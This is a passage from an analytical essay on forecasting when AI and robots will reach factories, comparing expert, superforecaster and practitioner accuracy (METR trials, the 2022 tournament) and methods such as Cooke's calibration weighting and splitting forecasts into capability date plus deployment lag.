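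Some of the panel's nearer-term forecasts already look too slow. One question was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, more than seven months before the deadline, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

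An earlier round of forecasts was less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, five years earlier than the median forecast. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five of them.

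Both misses are about software and in the same direction, and giving more weight to cautious people would have made both worse. The institute's reports on these rounds don't compare the groups' accuracy, so they can't show whether economists or AI scientists came closer.

### The 2022 tournament, by group

The institute has published scores for an older exercise, its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and covers the questions with the largest surprises. Its first four rows show the probability that each group gave to what happened.

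| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
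| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 a kilo | $3.50 a kilo | $7.50 a kilo |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in every row. That made them more accurate about AI tests and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress depends on building plants. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture. This is limited evidence, because different people answered the AI and climate questions and only two questions covered hydrogen and carbon capture. But the pattern matches earlier robot forecasts, in which people who knew the technology well expected machines to spread much sooner than they did.

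Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So having some knowledge or skill helped a lot, but the kind made little difference. Individual specialists and superforecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

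### Forecasts about software developers

One experiment put the same question to practitioners and outside experts and scored their answers, though the practitioners were programmers, not factory managers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tools were those of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

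Before each random assignment, the developers estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. METR also gave academics and AI company staff details of the trial's design and asked them to predict its result.

| Who | Expected change in the time a task takes | Distance from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% shorter | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 57 points |
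| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter | 43 points |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter | 39 points |
| Measured result | 19% longer | |

The developers' forecast came closest but got the direction of the effect wrong. Their estimate was barely more accurate after months of using the tools, when they still believed they had saved time. A plant's operators could be equally mistaken about whether a new camera has sped up their line, unless somebody measures the output.

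The tools have improved a lot since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that, for the original developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

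METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR believes AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

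If the 18% is roughly right, the developers' original forecast of 24% was about a year too early. A factory making an equivalent mistake would order robots a year before they were good enough.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. That may be the best argument for telling forecasters about past errors before asking for their estimates.

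### Averaging and weighting

The simplest way to give practitioners weight is to average their forecasts with the researchers'. Suppose researchers expect a technology to reach ordinary factories in 2030 and practitioners expect 2038. If it arrives in 2033, the average of 2034 is closer than either forecast. If it arrives in 2042, the average is off by eight years, while the practitioners are off by four. Averaging helps most when the groups err in opposite directions. In METR's first trial, everyone erred in the same direction. The three forecasts made beforehand averaged a 34% time reduction, which was less accurate than the developers' own forecast.

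The 2022 tournament is better evidence for averaging forecasts. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It was also somewhat more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

The weight practitioners get in an average also depends on whether each person or each group counts equally. If ten plant managers joined LEAP's 339 experts and each person counted equally, the managers would have about 3% of the weight. If the organisers instead averaged the two groups' medians, the managers would have half. Neither choice is based on evidence about accuracy.

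Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their measured skill. Each expert answers perhaps ten test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should then fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

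The method compares these expected shares, p, with the shares the expert actually achieved, s:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With N questions, a chi-squared test on 2 × N × I with three degrees of freedom gives this probability. The method multiplies the calibration score by a score for narrow ranges, because a range of "one week to twenty years" is seldom useful, even though it is nearly always right. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

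Suppose an integrator and an AI researcher each answer ten questions about how long past installations took. For the integrator, none of the true answers falls below the low value, five fall in the next band, four in the next and one above the high value. This makes I 0.075 and the calibration score about 0.68. For the researcher, the counts in the same order are one, three, three and three, which makes I about 0.36 and the score about 0.06. Even if the researcher scores twice as high as the integrator for narrow ranges, the integrator gets about 84% of the weight.

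In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies that had used the method. They set the weights with most of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. The weighted combination beat a simple average in 26 of the 33.

The choice of test questions could decide who does better at forecasting AI in factories. Questions about installation times would favour integrators, and questions about next year's benchmark scores would favour researchers. Skill on test questions also may not carry over to distant forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with people's views about risks in 2100, so it couldn't be used to choose between those views.

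Cooke's method picks out experts who are already well calibrated. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes a way to make experts less overconfident, in which technical specialists and people who understand adoption and public policy repeatedly inform each other's judgements. In the pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received none. Outcomes have too often fallen outside experts' ranges, so wider ranges should help, though they aren't necessarily more accurate. For AI in factories, the briefing might cover shutdown calendars, safety validation and how long it takes to hire an integrator.

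### Dating the capability and the lag separately

Another option is to ask each group only about what it knows. Researchers give a date for the capability, practitioners estimate the deployment lag, and the forecaster adds the two. Good forecasters often break up questions this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland began his forecast of self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 2030 by dividing the question into parts. Ayres and Miller did much the same for robots in 1981.

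Here is an invented example for a robot that can load any casting into any machine tool. Researchers give a 30% chance that it will first exist in 2027, 40% for 2029 and 30% for 2033. Practitioners give a 30% chance that routine use will follow three years later, 40% six years later and 30% twelve years later. The table shows when routine use would begin in each combination.

| | Lag of 3 years (30%) | Lag of 6 years (40%) | Lag of 12 years (30%) |
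|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in 2027 (30%) | 2030 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Capability in 2029 (40%) | 2032 | 2035 | 2041 |
| Capability in 2033 (30%) | 2036 | 2039 | 2045 |

If the capability date and the lag are independent, routine use has a 9% chance of starting by 2030, 49% by 2035 and 91% by 2041. The lag contributes about 70% of the variance in the start date, so the forecaster would learn more from better information about installations than from a better AI timeline.

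But the two parts are probably not independent, because if AI arrives later, better AI engineers will be available to install it. Suppose the six-year lag consists of three years of engineering and three years of everything else, such as shutdowns, safety approval, negotiations and waiting for equipment. Suppose also that AI doubles the speed of engineering every two years from 2028, and that each rollout keeps the engineering speed it started with.

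| Capability arrives | Engineering | Everything else | Routine use begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 3 years | 3 years | Start of 2034 |
| Start of 2030 | 1.5 years | 3 years | Mid-2034 |
| Start of 2032 | 9 months | 3 years | Autumn 2035 |

A two-year error in the capability date, from 2028 to 2030, now moves routine use by only six months, while a two-year error in the practitioners' estimate of everything else moves it by two years. Even if engineering took no time, routine use would begin three years after the capability. Forecasters should therefore ask practitioners how long each step takes and why, since a single total doesn't show which part AI could shorten. A plant also has a reason to wait, since a project that starts two years later finishes almost as soon.

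The lag could shrink further if companies prepared before the capability arrived. Hyundai and its union agreed in 2023 on a casting technology planned for 2026, so they had finished some of the negotiation before the equipment was due.

Researchers and practitioners also have to mean the same thing by "capability". A researcher might date it from a demonstration with a 90% success rate, while a practitioner might start the lag at 99.9%. Neither would count the time between the two, which is about a year at the pace Xiaomi's robots improved in 2026. Karger and colleagues' definition already requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people, so a practitioner who adds the time needed to reach that standard would count it twice.

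There is little direct evidence that splitting a forecast this way improves it. The closest support comes from an energy study in which Sievert and colleagues divided the work similarly and got fairly good results.

### Where no machine has to be installed

An adoption lag estimated from factory equipment would be far too long for software that people use on computers they already have. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, METR put Claude Code's share of all commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 4%. By then many developers in METR's study were refusing to work without AI. Adopting these tools did not require shutting down a plant, and developers could delete any result they disliked.

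In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that robots can't be copied like software and have to be built. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, they argue, demand would be almost unlimited, but supply would still depend on how fast companies could build factories and obtain components.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argues that technologies that reshaped the economy each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. His examples include electrification, air travel and container shipping. These all needed heavy investment in equipment, so they are reasonable comparisons for humanoid robots but poor ones for AI agents. His timeline is also for changing the whole economy, and a single plant can rely on a new machine decades earlier.

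Experts expect software to spread quickly. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median member of the public forecast 10%, as did the median economist in Karger and colleagues' study. However, adopting a tool doesn't always make work faster. The developers in METR's first trial adopted AI quickly and still took longer to finish their tasks.

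The same factory can use both kinds of AI. The Census Bureau's surveys suggested that manufacturers' offices have adopted AI well ahead of their production lines. In the bracket plant, the purchasing department could start using an AI agent this week, while the robot that loads castings would first need a fixture, a safety assessment and a shutdown. If a forecaster asked the plant's manager for a single date for "AI", the answer would fit neither the agent nor the robot.
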